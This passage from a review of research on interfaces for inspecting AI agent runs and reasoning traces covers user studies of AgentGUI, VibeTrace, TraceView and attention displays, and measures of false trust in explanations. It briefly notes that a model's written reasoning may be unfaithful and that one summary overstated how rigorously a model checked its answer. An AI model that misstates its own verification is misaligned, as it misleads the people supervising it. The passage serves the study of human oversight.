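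AgentGUI shows several agents at once, with a timeline and an activity feed for each. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to look up facts about agent runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and their accuracy was 93 per cent, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with an existing viewer. Without one score of 50 per cent, the existing viewer's average accuracy would be about 84 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small and that the participants were much alike.

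These gains in speed are larger than any from a diagram of pure reasoning. This is partly because finding a file or a failed command is mostly searching, which a good layout makes faster. The researchers also wrote the questions for their own tools. The AgentGUI quiz told people where to look in each interface, which made the comparison fairer but the task easier than real supervision.

The logs are also a more reliable basis for a picture than the model's written reasoning. If the program recorded a failed command, the command failed, whatever the model later wrote about it. In a second study of VibeTrace, with eight experienced users, one person saw three red boxes in one branch of a long run. The first marked a harmless limit on web searches, and the other two appeared because the agent had no tool for writing files. That diagnosis doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning being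 faithful, although an arrow from a thought to an action would still depend on it.

VibeTrace also turns users' corrections into instructions for later tasks. Yan and colleagues report that this raised an agent's success rate from 65 to 68 per cent, but their experiment used a benchmark's automatic checker in place of users.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) had the smallest sample, with five researchers surveyed after using the tool to inspect an agent repairing software. All five rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for efficiency compared with raw logs, but their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Participants wanted short summaries in the boxes instead of codes such as "T0", and some found the diagonal links hard to interpret. Sajadi and colleagues present the survey as design feedback, and it did not measure performance on a task.

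### Attention and attribution displays

There are few controlled studies of people using attention or attribution displays, and apparently none in which people used BertViz or Transformers Interpret to answer questions about a current language model. Developers of attention viewers tend to rely instead on worked examples and expert opinion, as *AttentionViz* (2023) does.

The most relevant study of text is *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025). Medical experts sorted research articles by study type, with help from the model XLNet and displays of its attention weights. The model classified the articles accurately, but the experts did not find the weights particularly helpful for explaining its predictions. Their opinion varied considerably with how the weights were displayed, so a poor rating for one heat map may not apply to another display of the same weights.

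In an older experiment, reported in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people saw a picture and a question about it, and predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Some also saw a map of the model's attention. People did little better than chance with or without the map, even when offered a bonus for accuracy. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, but a model can attend to the right place and still answer wrongly.

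Readers of a text display could easily make the same mistake. In the clips problem, thick lines to "48" and "half" would look reassuring even if the model answered 74. This study is a reason to test text displays in the same way, but it can't replace those tests because it used a different kind of model and task.

### Trust in wrong answers

A neat diagram might make a wrong answer more convincing, or it might make the mistake easier to see. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the first danger for written explanations:

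$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people judged correct}}{\text{all answers that people judged correct}}$$

People who saw a reasoning trace judged 64.5 per cent of answers to be correct, but 41.9 per cent of those were wrong. People who saw a summary of the reasoning judged 58.5 per cent to be correct, and 43.6 per cent of those were wrong. Either way, about a quarter of all the answers were wrong but accepted. Traces and after-the-fact explanations led people to accept more answers. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer.

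The false trust rate depends partly on how many answers are wrong. If half are wrong and a person accepts every answer, the rate is 50 per cent. These rates can be used to compare conditions within this experiment, but not to predict how often people will be fooled elsewhere. The experiment also used text explanations, so it does not show what a diagram would add.

The text in a diagram can sound more confident than the reasoning it summarises. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that explanations, even incorrect ones, often make a system seem more reliable, and treats tone as a possible cause separate from correctness. In ReTrace's version of the wallet trace, Gemini's summary says the model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods", while DeepSeek's own wording was closer to "Let me double-check" and "I think that's it".

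Other results suggest the opposite. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people who read graphs missed fewer planted errors than people who read text. Some of ReTrace's participants became more doubtful when they saw how often the model had checked itself, although most said that understanding the process increased their trust. Felder and colleagues conclude that such diagrams help people to trust a model only as much as they should. Their study could not test whether confidence fell when the answer was wrong, which they needed to show, because nearly everyone judged the answers correctly.

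Hippo's results are mixed. Participants felt more confident in their decision with the tree (6.06 against 5.06), but this difference only just reached significance and was one of nine that Pang and colleagues tested. Seven people said they read the model's response more cautiously than with plain text, seven said less cautiously, and two reported no change. One of the less cautious participants reasonably expected the response to agree with their feedback, but a response can do that and still be bad advice.

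People's reported trust in a model may also differ from how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that sets the claims in a model's answer beside evidence from research papers. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this display than with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less. One explanation the researchers offer is that the display made the whole system seem more trustworthy, which offset participants' doubts about the model.

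None of the experiments covered here compares a diagram of a long trace with the plain text on a balanced mix of right and wrong answers. A good experiment would use the model's own errors, on problems too hard for participants to solve in their heads. It would include a version of the text with headings and summaries, to separate the effect of the drawing from the effect of its words, and a group that sees only the answer. The researchers would count both the wrong answers people accepted and the right ones they rejected, because a tool that makes people doubt every answer would look good if only accepted wrong answers were counted.
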